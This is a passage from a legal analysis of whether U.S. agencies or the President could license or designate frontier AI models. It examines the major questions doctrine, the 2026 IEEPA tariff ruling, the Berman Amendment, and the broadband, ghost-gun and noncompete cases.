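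Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Biden v. Nebraska* but wrote separately to argue that the doctrine is part of reading words in context, not a clear-statement rule. In her main example, which the blog post *Justice Barrett's Concurrence in Biden V Nebraska* (2023) singles out, a parent leaves her children with a babysitter for the weekend and tells the babysitter to make sure they have fun. The babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip is fun, but most people would say that the parent had not authorized it. They might think differently if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

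Barrett applies the same common sense to Congress, which she expects to decide important subjects itself and leave the details to agencies. In a passage reproduced in *Some Thoughts on Biden v. Nebraska*, she distinguishes this expectation from a rule that "discourages Congress from empowering agencies", since a court can expect clear authorization without trying to stop Congress from giving it.

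Kagan agreed that judges should read statutes in context and with common sense, but she thought the earlier cases did no more than that. She argued that the agencies lost those cases because they had moved outside their expertise and their claims conflicted with other parts of the statute. She thought neither was true of the Clean Power Plan, since the EPA was regulating pollution from power plants and nothing else in the Clean Air Act ruled out its approach. She also argued that "best system" was broad but not vague, and that Congress chose the phrase because it knew the best system would change. She accused the majority of using the doctrine as a "get-out-of-text-free" card.

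Gorsuch replied that the Court had never required a mismatch between an agency and its task before applying the major questions doctrine. In 1980, for instance, four justices demanded a clear mandate from Congress for a workplace safety agency's regulation of workplace carcinogens.

In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student loan case, Kagan (2023) again accused the Court of exceeding its proper role. The majority answered that the loan plan would have failed even under ordinary interpretation. Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* quotes the majority's view that the Act gave no authority for the plan, "let alone" clear authorization. Roberts wrote that to "modify" rules is to change them moderately, and that the Secretary was rewriting them.

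Some critics of Barrett's account are not defending the agencies' side in these cases. Shugerman (2023) finds her opinion so unconvincing that he thinks it confirms how unsettled the doctrine's basis is. He reads Roberts as relying more on the legislation's purpose than on its text. His criticism of Barrett has some merit, because her babysitter example works only if judges and members of Congress share a sense of what is normal, and the justices plainly disagreed about what was normal in climate policy.

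The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against regulation. Its paper *The major questions doctrine at a crossroads* explains that under Barrett's version, the doctrine should matter mainly when a statute has more than one plausible meaning, because a meaning with enormous consequences is less likely to be the best one. Gorsuch's version could restrict an agency even where the wording is broad. By the end of 2023 only Alito had joined Gorsuch's concurrence and nobody had joined Barrett's, so an agency had to prepare for both.

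### Scoring the licensing order

The table compares the licensing order, which bans releasing large models without approval, to a second hypothetical rule under the same general statute. The second rule only requires developers to report their safety tests. "Strong" means the sign strongly suggests a major question.

| Sign | Licensing order | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Economic weight | Strong | Weak |
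| Novelty | Strong | Moderate |
| Old statute with another focus | Strong | Strong |
| Poor match with the agency's expertise | Depends on the department | Usually weak |
| Bills Congress did not pass | Moderate | Weak to moderate |

The Secretary would argue that the economic burden is small because few companies train models this large, testing costs little compared with training, and most applications would succeed. But in *West Virginia*, Roberts considered how far the EPA's theory would let it go, and worried that the agency might force coal plants to stop making power. A court taking the same approach here would ask what happens if the Secretary refuses every application or takes two years to decide each one. The developers could not sell their most valuable products, and their customers could not use them.

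Novelty would also count heavily against the department, unless it had long used the same provision to approve other products before their release. The age of the statute would count heavily too. Gorsuch accepts that old laws can apply to things nobody foresaw, but he sees a warning sign when an agency uses a law about one problem to solve another. Opponents of the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements made a similar argument about a provision from 1914.

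The Secretary has a better chance on expertise than on any of the other signs. A department that has spent decades assessing which technologies could help a foreign military would have a better claim to judge a model's dangers than one that inspects workplaces. But the EPA knew a great deal about pollution from power plants and still lost on this point, because Roberts held that the relevant expertise was in running an electricity grid. A developer could similarly argue that the Secretary's staff may understand weapons but have no special knowledge of how fast a civilian industry should move.

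In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced AI models, and Congress has not adopted the idea. This is weaker evidence against the Secretary's authority than the EPA faced, because Congress had considered detailed carbon-trading bills over many years, while the senators published only an outline. Still, the developer's lawyers would argue that the Secretary was trying to do alone what Congress had chosen not to do.

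Given these signs together, a court would probably find that the licensing order raises a major question. The Secretary would then need clear authorization. The three invented clauses from the discussion of *Loper Bright* would produce different results, again assuming that each comes with a power to forbid release.

A clause about "unsafe products" would almost certainly fail because, as with "system", a great many things could fit the description. A clause covering any "frontier model, as defined by the Secretary by rule" would almost certainly succeed, because Congress would have named both the subject and the official in charge of it.

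The clause about "such technologies as the Secretary finds essential to national security" is harder. The discretion that helps the Secretary under *Loper Bright* counts for less when the question is major. The HEROES Act also let the Secretary of Education act as he "deems necessary", and the Court still ruled against him. Gorsuch would probably find the clause too general. Kagan might well uphold it, reasoning that Congress used broad words because it could not know which technologies would matter later. Barrett would want more context, including whether the department had licensed comparable technologies under the clause before, just as the babysitter's earlier trips matter in her hypothetical.

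The reporting duty would be much more likely to avoid the doctrine. A developer could release its model on schedule, and complying would mostly take staff time. In *West Virginia*, Roberts distinguished a rule that incidentally reduces coal's market share from one that sets that share. Reporting might lead some developers to delay a release, but the Secretary would not be deciding which models the public could have.

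The reporting duty would still apply an old law to a new subject, as would almost any attempt to regulate AI under existing statutes. The Court has not held that this alone makes a question major. Such a rule would prevent agencies from applying any old law to a new technology without returning to Congress. Even if the reporting duty raises only an ordinary question, it would have to rest on the best reading of the statute.

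### Is designating an AI model a major question?

A government lawyer could argue that designating AI models does not belong with the cases on the Court's list. OSHA's rule reached 84 million people and the loan plan 43 million, while a threshold of 10^26 operations reaches a few wealthy companies. Designation by itself also only puts a model in a category. If Congress told a department to protect the country from dangerous technology, deciding that one model is dangerous would be the kind of judgment Congress wanted the department's experts to make. Kagan's test supports this argument, because the department would be working within its field and might not contradict anything else in its statute.

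The developers have a good answer to the point about numbers. The Clean Power Plan regulated power plants, which the EPA had regulated for decades, and the Court was concerned about everyone who used their electricity. A licensing system for frontier models would likewise affect every business that planned to build on the next model. The doctrine might apply even if the system's costs were modest. By 2022 the EPA had concluded that the plan would probably have made no difference to the industry, and the majority still treated it as transformative. The developers would add that Americans are arguing about how strictly to control AI, and that the Court has treated an "earnest and profound debate" as a reason to leave a decision to Congress.

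On the licensing order, the developers have the stronger argument. The government's argument leaves out the consequences of designation, and a power to keep a whole class of products off the market is much greater than a power to list them. The government's argument works better when an agency does something familiar. If a department has kept a list of sensitive technologies for many years and adds one AI model to it, with the same consequences as every other item, a court might treat that as the department's normal work, even if the model is worth billions of dollars to its developer. The department would still have to persuade the court that Congress meant the list to include things like AI models.

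## The 2026 tariff ruling: emergency and national security statutes

Officials who want to designate AI models have mostly looked to emergency and national security statutes. The major questions doctrine grew out of cases on domestic subjects such as power plants and student loans, so the government could argue that it does not apply to those statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. The Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the President economic tools against foreign threats. Six justices agreed that the Act does not authorize tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

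### The words "regulate ... importation"

To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. He may then investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various dealings in property, including its import, export, transfer and use. A foreign country or foreign national must have some interest in the property.

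In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. He imposed a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and he changed the rates often. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases. The government defended the tariffs solely on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

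Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that this power does not include taxation. Many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. Roberts added that the Act's other eight verbs all describe ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and none of them raises revenue. In her concurrence, Justice Kagan paired the Act's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction to count 99 possible powers, and noted that the 98 besides the disputed one have nothing to do with raising money.

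Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the result made little sense because nobody disputed that the President could use IEEPA to stop all imports from China, yet under the ruling he could not charge a $1 tariff on them. Kavanaugh also noted that President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and that a specialized appeals court upheld it in 1975 under the same words in an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years later. Roberts answered that one limited ruling by a specialized court had not settled what the words meant, and that a tariff is a different kind of measure from a ban because it collects money for the Treasury.

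An order on AI models would probably rely on the powers to "prevent" and "prohibit", which the U.S. Supreme Court did not narrow. The Court ruled out tariffs but otherwise declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends. The decision would be a serious obstacle, however, to an order that let a developer sell access abroad in return for giving the government a share of the revenue, since that would look like a tax on exports.

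### Who joined what

Roberts had a majority for Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B of his opinion, which cover the facts, Congress's power to tax and the meaning of the Act. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Part II-A-2, on the major questions doctrine, and Part III, the short conclusion, so the nine justices split into three groups of three.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Did the President need clear authorization? | Is there an exception for foreign affairs? |
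|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes | Not for tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary interpretation was enough | Did not address it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, but he had it anyway | Yes |

In Part II-A-2, Roberts argued that the doctrine applies with particular force when the President claims Congress's power to raise money. When Congress had previously let Presidents set tariffs, it used words like "duty" and capped the rate, limited the duration or required an investigation first. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's almost 50 years. The stakes were also much larger than in the earlier cases. The government cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, about nine times the value of the student loans in *Biden v. Nebraska*.

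Kagan used much of the same evidence but said she needed no special rule to reach the result. Gorsuch accused her of applying the major questions doctrine without admitting it. He noted that she had read broad words broadly in the cases on power plants, vaccines and student loans but was now reading equally broad words narrowly. Kagan replied that she "almost" regretted having to tell him she was not a convert. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ronald Levin finds Gorsuch's criticism odd because judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the context differs. Levin is right about that, but Gorsuch did show that much of Kagan's "context" overlaps with the signs of a major question.

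Gorsuch and Barrett also continued their argument about where the doctrine comes from. Gorsuch now traced it to old rules under which agents and corporations could use an extraordinary power only if someone had expressly given it to them. One of his examples is an 1857 case from Cahaba, Alabama. The town's charter let it license liquor sellers. The town set the fee at $1,000 and jailed James Burnett after he failed to pay the fine for selling without a licence. The court sided with Burnett because such a high fee amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly allow. A developer could make the same argument against a licensing system so strict that no model could qualify.

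Barrett replied that clues short of an express statement can be enough, although she saw none in IEEPA. In her view, the Court has not "(yet, anyway)" adopted the stronger rule Gorsuch wants. Gorsuch denied demanding particular words and said that "tax on imported goods" would have been as good as "tariff".

### Emergencies, foreign affairs and the President

The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected almost the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, which also concerned an emergency law. He worried that emergency powers encourage Presidents to find emergencies. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago, and Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end one against the President's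 wishes. Kavanaugh answered that the Act has real limits, including reports to Congress and a default limit of one year on each emergency. But a President can renew an emergency, and the number still in force suggests the one-year limit is weak.

Kavanaugh's argument about foreign affairs is stronger. He wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. The doctrine assumes that Congress keeps important decisions for itself, and he thought this was wrong in foreign affairs, where Congress has given Presidents wide discretion since the 1790s. He relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war with each other.

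The government had conceded that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress had delegated it in vague words. He left open how he would treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Gorsuch accepted that the major questions doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may have less force when those powers overlap with Congress's, as they do over the armed forces. But he thought Kavanaugh's exception would cover almost anything, since climate change and the pandemic were also global problems and the Court had applied the doctrine in cases about both. He also noted that the law in *Curtiss-Wright* covered one class of goods and two countries, and required the President to find first that a ban might help restore peace. Kavanaugh objected that judges would struggle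 to decide when the President's own powers were involved.

This disagreement matters for AI because trade in models is foreign commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Gorsuch quoted one scholar who said the President has no independent power to regulate foreign commerce directly, and two others who saw no obvious connection between IEEPA and the President's independent powers. So Gorsuch might well apply the doctrine in full to an IEEPA order on AI models, unless the order also involved something like military operations.

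The government might also argue that the major questions doctrine restrains agencies but not the President, who is elected and has constitutional powers of his own. Roberts applied it to the President without discussing the difference. Neither of Kavanaugh's two reasons for voting to uphold the tariffs was that the doctrine covers only agencies. He did think the government's case was stronger because tariffs are a normal part of a President's work, and Gorsuch agreed. But Gorsuch also saw a special danger in reading a statute to give the President too much power, because a President can veto any bill that would take it back. A statute that names the President may therefore help the government show expertise, but it probably will not stop a court from applying the doctrine.

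Justice Clarence Thomas had a different theory, which no other justice joined. He thinks the only power the Constitution stops Congress from delegating is the power to make rules for taking away people's life, liberty or property. He considers importing goods a privilege, so Congress can give the President as much control over it as it likes. Gorsuch objected that the Constitution lists foreign trade among the powers of Congress and draws no such distinction.

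### What the ruling leaves as binding law

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with a majority are binding. Lower courts must therefore accept that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs and follow the majority's reading of "regulate" and the words around it. They do not have to follow Part II-A-2, where Roberts discussed emergencies and foreign affairs. But *Biden v. Nebraska* still binds them, and a majority in that case refused to read a domestic statute more generously just because it dealt with emergencies.

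Levin thinks the ruling weakened the major questions doctrine. He points out that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided the case differently without it. He also thinks Barrett reduced the doctrine to ordinary interpretation, which would make her support for it "nominal at best". He concludes in The Regulatory Review that the doctrine will survive but may matter less than people expected.

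The major questions doctrine still seems to have enough support to matter in domestic cases. Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that demanded clear authorization. The three dissenters still accept the doctrine outside foreign affairs, and one of them, Kavanaugh, called himself a "strong proponent" of it. In all, six justices would consider the doctrine if a department used a domestic statute to license AI models.

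The position is much less certain for a foreign affairs statute. Kavanaugh's group would not apply the major questions doctrine there, and Kagan's group rejects the doctrine's demand for special clarity in any context. Six justices might therefore read such a statute in the ordinary way. The government could still lose, since Kagan's group read IEEPA that way and ruled against the President.

Levin reports that Trump has reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and challengers have already sued over those in the lower courts. Most of the alternative statutes that Kavanaugh listed in his dissent expressly mention duties or surcharges, so cases about them may depend more on the statutes' conditions and limits than on the major questions doctrine.

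### An IEEPA order on AI models

Suppose the President declares an emergency because foreign governments are using American AI models to plan cyberattacks. He forbids US companies without a licence to give customers in certain countries access to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

This order fits the words of IEEPA fairly well. The Act lets the President act through "licenses" and prohibit exports and other transactions. The government could argue that a foreign customer who pays for access has an interest in the property involved. A developer might answer that a customer who sends questions to a computer in Virginia receives only a service, not property. But the Act also covers "transactions involving" property, which gives the government some basis for a reply.

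The order would also resemble past IEEPA orders more closely than the tariffs did. Presidents have issued about 4.5 executive orders a year under IEEPA since 1990, according to Congressional Research Service figures that Gorsuch cited. They have used it to block diamonds from a rebel regime in Sierra Leone and to ban dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. In 2024 the Treasury used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies developing certain AI systems, partly on the basis of training compute. An order that cuts off particular countries also resembles the arms ban in *Curtiss-Wright*, although Congress had named the weapons there and has not named AI models in IEEPA. Most of the justices would probably accept that the President has this power, subject to the Act's exceptions.

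The president would also have a good case for banning American companies from using a model owned by a Chinese company. The foreign interest in the property would be obvious, and so would the foreign source of the threat if the government feared that the model sent data to Beijing.

IEEPA would be a poor basis for the hypothetical licensing order because that order also covers releases within the United States. If an American company trains a model and sells it to American customers, it is hard to identify a foreign interest in the property. The government might point to the company's foreign shareholders, since the Act covers "any interest". But that reading would bring most large American companies under the Act whenever the President declared an emergency. The majority described the Act's powers as tools for dealing with foreign actors and with Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and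 a purely domestic release involves neither. Even Thomas might object, because his theory gives Congress less freedom to delegate power over domestic trade.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fall between these cases. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on the internet cannot easily keep them from people in a particular country, so an order against foreign access would in practice forbid publication at home too. That would make the order hard to defend as a normal trade sanction and strengthen the developer's argument that it raised a major question.

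### The Berman Amendment

Even if IEEPA's general wording authorizes an order, one of the Act's exceptions may bar it. The most important exception for AI is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994. It denies the President any authority under IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. It covers any format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Kavanaugh cited IEEPA's list of exceptions as one reason the Act is not a "blank check", so the amendment would bind the President even on the dissenters' broad reading of his powers.

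A developer could argue that a model's weights are information in the ordinary sense, since they are a file of numbers that people can copy and study. The government would reply that the statute's examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to, and that a model is closer to a machine. But the examples include CD-ROMs, which can hold programs as well as encyclopedias, so they do not settle the question. The government's argument would be stronger for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself than for one that only writes essays.

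The word "indirectly" gives developers another argument, because most chatbots produce text and images. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal trial judges blocked the restrictions, partly because they thought the government was probably regulating the videos and other material that users exchanged. President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021, before an appeals court ruled. A chatbot company could likewise argue that cutting off its foreign customers stops the export of everything the model would have written for them.

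But TikTok's users were sharing videos they had already made, whereas a chatbot writes its answers on request. Treasury regulations limit the exemption to materials that were "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A federal appeals court accepted that limit in 2011, in the case of a chemical engineer whose business with Iranian companies included software. Under that limit, finished weights could qualify for the exemption, but a chatbot's future answers would not. The limit does not appear in the statute, though, and the 2011 ruling came while *Chevron* was still in force. A court outside that circuit would now have to decide for itself whether the Treasury's reading is the best one.

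The Berman Amendment's exemption does not protect exports that the government already controls under export-control law for certain national security, nonproliferation or counter-terrorism reasons. The amendment also limits only the President's powers under IEEPA, so it does not restrict the separate export-control statute. The government therefore has a good reason to use export-control law to restrict foreign access to a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

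## Broadband, ghost guns and noncompetes: new subjects under old civilian statutes

IEEPA gives the President little power over what American companies sell to American customers, so an agency that wanted to designate AI models used domestically would probably need a civilian statute, such as one about communications, consumer protection or product safety. Between August 2024 and March 2025, federal courts ruled on three agencies' attempts to do something new under an old civilian statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lost over broadband and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost over noncompete agreements, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) won over kits for building guns at home.

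### Two definitions for internet providers

Under the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress updated in 1996, a communications company's duties depend on the service it offers. A company that offers a "telecommunications service" is a common carrier, like a telephone company, and must charge reasonable rates, treat its customers alike and let other carriers connect to its network. A company that offers an "information service" does not have those duties. Classifying broadband is therefore much like designating an AI model, because one decision about a category determines how heavily the government regulates an industry.

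The FCC treated internet access as an "information service" from 1998 until 2015, when it reclassified it as a "telecommunications service" under President Obama. It reversed that decision in 2018 under President Trump, then returned to "telecommunications service" in 2024 under President Biden. Both times it chose that classification to impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 orders, even though they contradicted each other, because *Chevron* required only a permissible reading of the statute.

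In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked for the best reading instead and set aside the 2024 order. The Act defines an information service as "the offering of a capability" for doing any of eight things with information "via telecommunications", including storing, processing and retrieving it. Telecommunications means sending the user's chosen information between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telecommunications service offers that transmission to the public for a fee.

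The FCC argued that broadband providers only move data, while sites such as Netflix and Google supply the information. The judges thought this ignored the words "offering of a capability". Under those words, a provider only has to let customers retrieve information, not process any itself, and broadband plainly lets them do so.

The FCC replied that this reasoning would also make telephone companies information services, since a caller gets information from the person at the other end. The court answered that "information" in this definition means something like data stored on a computer, whereas a telephone company transmits speech as the caller creates it. Voicemail stores speech, but the court treated it as a side service that doesn't change how telephone calls are classified.

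That distinction is subtle, but the court had other evidence. In the 1996 law, Congress praised the internet for growing with "a minimum of government regulation", and another provision treats a service providing internet access as an information service. The FCC had also read the definition that way soon after Congress enacted it, which counted against the agency.

The court acknowledged the FCC's expertise but said it could not override the statute's plain meaning. It also declined to treat *Brand X* (2005) as binding. In that case, the Supreme Court had used *Chevron* to uphold the FCC's 2002 decision that cable internet was an information service, and the providers argued that this settled the case in their favour. The judges replied that *Loper Bright* protects only rulings about "specific agency actions", and that the 2024 order was a different action from the 2002 decision. An agency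 that designates AI models could run into the same limit, because a ruling that used *Chevron* to uphold an earlier listing under some statute might protect only that listing.

The judges did not decide whether the major questions doctrine applied. An earlier panel had suspended the order in August 2024, partly because it thought the classification of broadband was probably a major question. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* presents the final ruling as an example of commentators' prediction that courts would need the doctrine less often once they stopped deferring to agencies. A court could likewise reject the hypothetical licensing order without deciding whether it raises a major question.

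### A term that Congress let the FCC define

The court dealt separately with mobile broadband, and this part of its opinion is more useful to someone drafting AI legislation. A mobile company is a common carrier if its service connects with "the public switched network", and Congress told the FCC to define that term by regulation. The FCC originally defined it as the telephone network, which uses ten-digit numbers. In 2015 and again in 2024, it added networks that use internet addresses, so the term covered mobile broadband.

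The FCC lost despite this express delegation because the Sixth Circuit thought the agency had exceeded the grant. The court found that "the public switched network" meant the telephone network when Congress passed the provision in 1993, and that the word "the" indicated a single network. It concluded that nothing in the statute let the FCC change that meaning to keep up with technology.

The reasoning is open to criticism because Congress had little reason to let the FCC define the term if it wanted the 1993 meaning to last forever. The D.C. Circuit accepted the wider definition in 2016, though under *Chevron*.

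The ruling makes even the widest of the three invented clauses look a little less secure. That clause covers any "frontier model, as defined by the Secretary by rule". Suppose Congress passed it in 2027, and by 2032 the most capable AI systems consisted of many small models working together. A developer could argue that "model" meant a single trained network in 2027 and that the Secretary cannot extend it to these systems. The Secretary would have a better answer than the FCC did, because "frontier" describes something that everyone in 2027 would have expected to change.

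### Gun kits

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires companies that make or sell firearms to get a licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and mark each gun with a serial number. It covers any "weapon" that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, or that is designed or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

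When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, few people could make a reliable gun at home. Companies now sell kits that a customer can finish with ordinary tools. Some claimed that the kits were not firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to any kit a buyer could readily complete.

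In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven Supreme Court justices rejected a challenge to the rule. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a pistol from it in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing before it is finished, as when a friend says he has bought a table from IKEA that he still has to assemble. The Act uses "weapon" in the same way. It lists starter guns, which fire only blanks until someone converts them, and that can take up to an hour, at least as long as assembling the kit.

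Gorsuch also counted ATF's consistency in its favour, citing *Loper Bright*. The rule covered some unfinished frames and receivers, and ATF had treated certain unfinished ones as firearms for decades. The challengers conceded that they had no "quarrel" with that practice. Gorsuch didn't mention the major questions doctrine, although he is its strongest advocate on the Court and the rule put many sellers under federal licensing for the first time. Perhaps he saw no need to, because licensing gun sellers is what the Act is for.

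Justice Thomas, one of two dissenters, pointed out that a 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a gun. Congress replaced those words in 1968 and kept only the frame and receiver, which suggests that it meant to leave other parts unregulated. The majority answered that the 1968 Act may well cover fewer parts than other gun laws and still cover some kits.

That answer was enough because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, an attack on the rule as a whole before ATF had enforced it against anyone, and argued that the Act covers no kits at all. They did not dispute the government's position that a rule can survive such a challenge even if it would be unlawful in some applications, so one qualifying kit defeated their argument. The Court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be before it stops being a weapon, or whether this is the right test for facial challenges to agency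 rules. Thomas and Justice Alito doubted that it is.

If the Secretary's statute covered "unsafe products" and a court applied the same test to a developer's challenge to the whole licensing order, the government might try to save the order by showing that a few of the listed models were unsafe. The developer would have a good reply, because ATF's rule repeated the statute's own standard and ATF still had to ask whether each kit was readily convertible. The licensing order uses training compute instead, so the Secretary would never ask whether a particular model was unsafe. The developer could also bring a narrower challenge, arguing only that the statute does not cover its own model.

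Justice Kavanaugh, concurring, worried that people acting in good faith could break the rule without realizing it, but noted that the Act punishes most such violations only if they are willful. Justice Sotomayor, also concurring, replied that a manufacturer unsure whether the rule covers its product can send it to ATF for a classification. An agency designating AI models one by one could offer developers the same service.

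Still, *VanDerStok* offers such an agency only limited help. Gorsuch stressed that the Act covers instruments of combat but not industrial tools, even those that fire something with an explosive charge. The Polymer80 kit's name made its intended use obvious. A general-purpose AI model that can write both a birthday poem and a computer virus has no single intended use, and a court would probably find it closer to a tool than a weapon.

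### The noncompete rule and its abandoned appeal

A noncompete agreement stops an employee from joining or starting a rival business after leaving a job. The FTC estimated that about 30 million Americans had one, roughly a fifth of the workforce. In April 2024 it issued a rule banning almost all of them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 directs the FTC to prevent "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC decided that noncompetes fit that description. It based its authority to issue the rule on section 6(g), which lets it "classify corporations" and make rules "for the purpose of carrying out" the Act.

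The company Ryan LLC and several business groups sued the FTC. On August 20, 2024, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Ada Brown of the Northern District of Texas held that section 6(g) is a "housekeeping statute" that lets the FTC organize its own procedures but not make competition rules that bind the public. She noted that the section contains no penalty for breaking a rule, although Congress usually includes one when it authorizes binding rules. The supposed power was also in an unlikely place, the second half of the seventh item on a list of twelve mostly investigative powers.

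The FTC's history supported the same conclusion. For its first 48 years, the agency denied having this power, and it issued no binding rule under section 6(g) between 1978 and the noncompete rule. In 1975 Congress expressly allowed it to make binding rules about "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", subject to extra procedures, but did not do the same for unfair methods of competition.

The FTC's case was better than this suggests. The appeals court in Washington held in 1973 that section 6(g) does allow binding rules, and the 1975 law stated that it did not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules about competition. Brown read those words as leaving open whether the FTC had such authority at all. McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff's *Ryan LLC v. FTC* notes that her decision conflicts with an earlier one from Pennsylvania on the same rule. It also quotes her further finding that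 the rule was arbitrary and capricious because it was "unreasonably overbroad without a reasonable explanation".

No appeals court reviewed the decision. According to the FTC, the government asked in March 2025 to pause the appeal and a second one from Florida, where another judge had ruled against the rule. On September 5 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop both. Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* reports that the appeals court dismissed the Texas appeal three days later. The firm's lawyers had won that case. The FTC deleted the rule from its regulations on February 12, 2026. A future commission could try again, because the 1973 decision is still precedent in Washington and other courts do not have to follow Brown.

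Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained why the FTC gave up on its noncompete rule. He had voted against the rule as a commissioner, and he called its illegality "patently obvious". He agreed that noncompetes can be harmful, but he wanted to challenge them through cases against individual employers and leave legislating to Congress and the states. The day before his statement, the FTC had stopped Gateway Pet Memorial Services from enforcing most of its noncompetes.

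### Why ATF won

How new the subject matter was does not explain these results. Home gun kits were the newest product in the three cases, and the agency that regulated them won. Noncompetes have existed for centuries, but it had been decades since the FTC used the power to make a binding competition rule. The FCC wanted to put broadband providers under duties that Congress had designed for telephone companies.

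ATF claimed less new authority than the FCC or the FTC. The Gun Control Act already covered things that were not yet working guns, and ATF wanted to add another item to that category, with the same duties for its sellers as for every other gun seller. Its rule extended its past practice without reversing it. The FCC had contradicted its own earlier position and the FTC had disclaimed the power it later used, so neither could present its reading as settled.

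Some of the difference came from how the parties argued. The gun companies claimed that no kit was ever a firearm, which was hard to defend. They might have won if they had challenged the rule only for a kit that takes days of skilled work to finish. The internet providers had less need to choose their facts carefully because the definition applied to all of them in the same way.

An agency that wants to designate AI models would also do best to add them to a category it already regulates. It should check what its own officials have said about the statute. If a previous administration concluded that the statute does not cover software, a developer will quote that conclusion in court.

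### The FTC and frontier models

Section 5 is the FTC's main power, which it mostly uses against one company at a time. It issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. The FTC could easily bring a case against a developer that advertised a model as safe after its own tests had shown it was unsafe, because that is ordinary deception.

Unfairness is harder to prove. Since 1994 the Act has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC might satisfy this test for a developer that released a model knowing that criminals were already using a test version to empty bank accounts. It would struggle to do so for a model that is merely powerful, because the injury would be speculative and the benefits large.

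The FTC has already reversed one attempt to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake product reviews, and a settlement barred the company from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order because it concluded that the complaint did not meet the Act's requirements.

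Even a successful FTC case would fall well short of designation. An order binds the company in the case and has to be fairly specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to stop doing. An order requiring a developer to "release only safe models" could fail for the same reason. The FTC can also ask a judge to block a practice that is about to break the law. This might stop a particular release, but the agency would need evidence about that release.

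Section 5 resembles a general rule in one respect. If the FTC finds after a full proceeding that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. A finding against one developer for hiding its test results could therefore deter others from doing so, but it would still define a practice and not a class of models.

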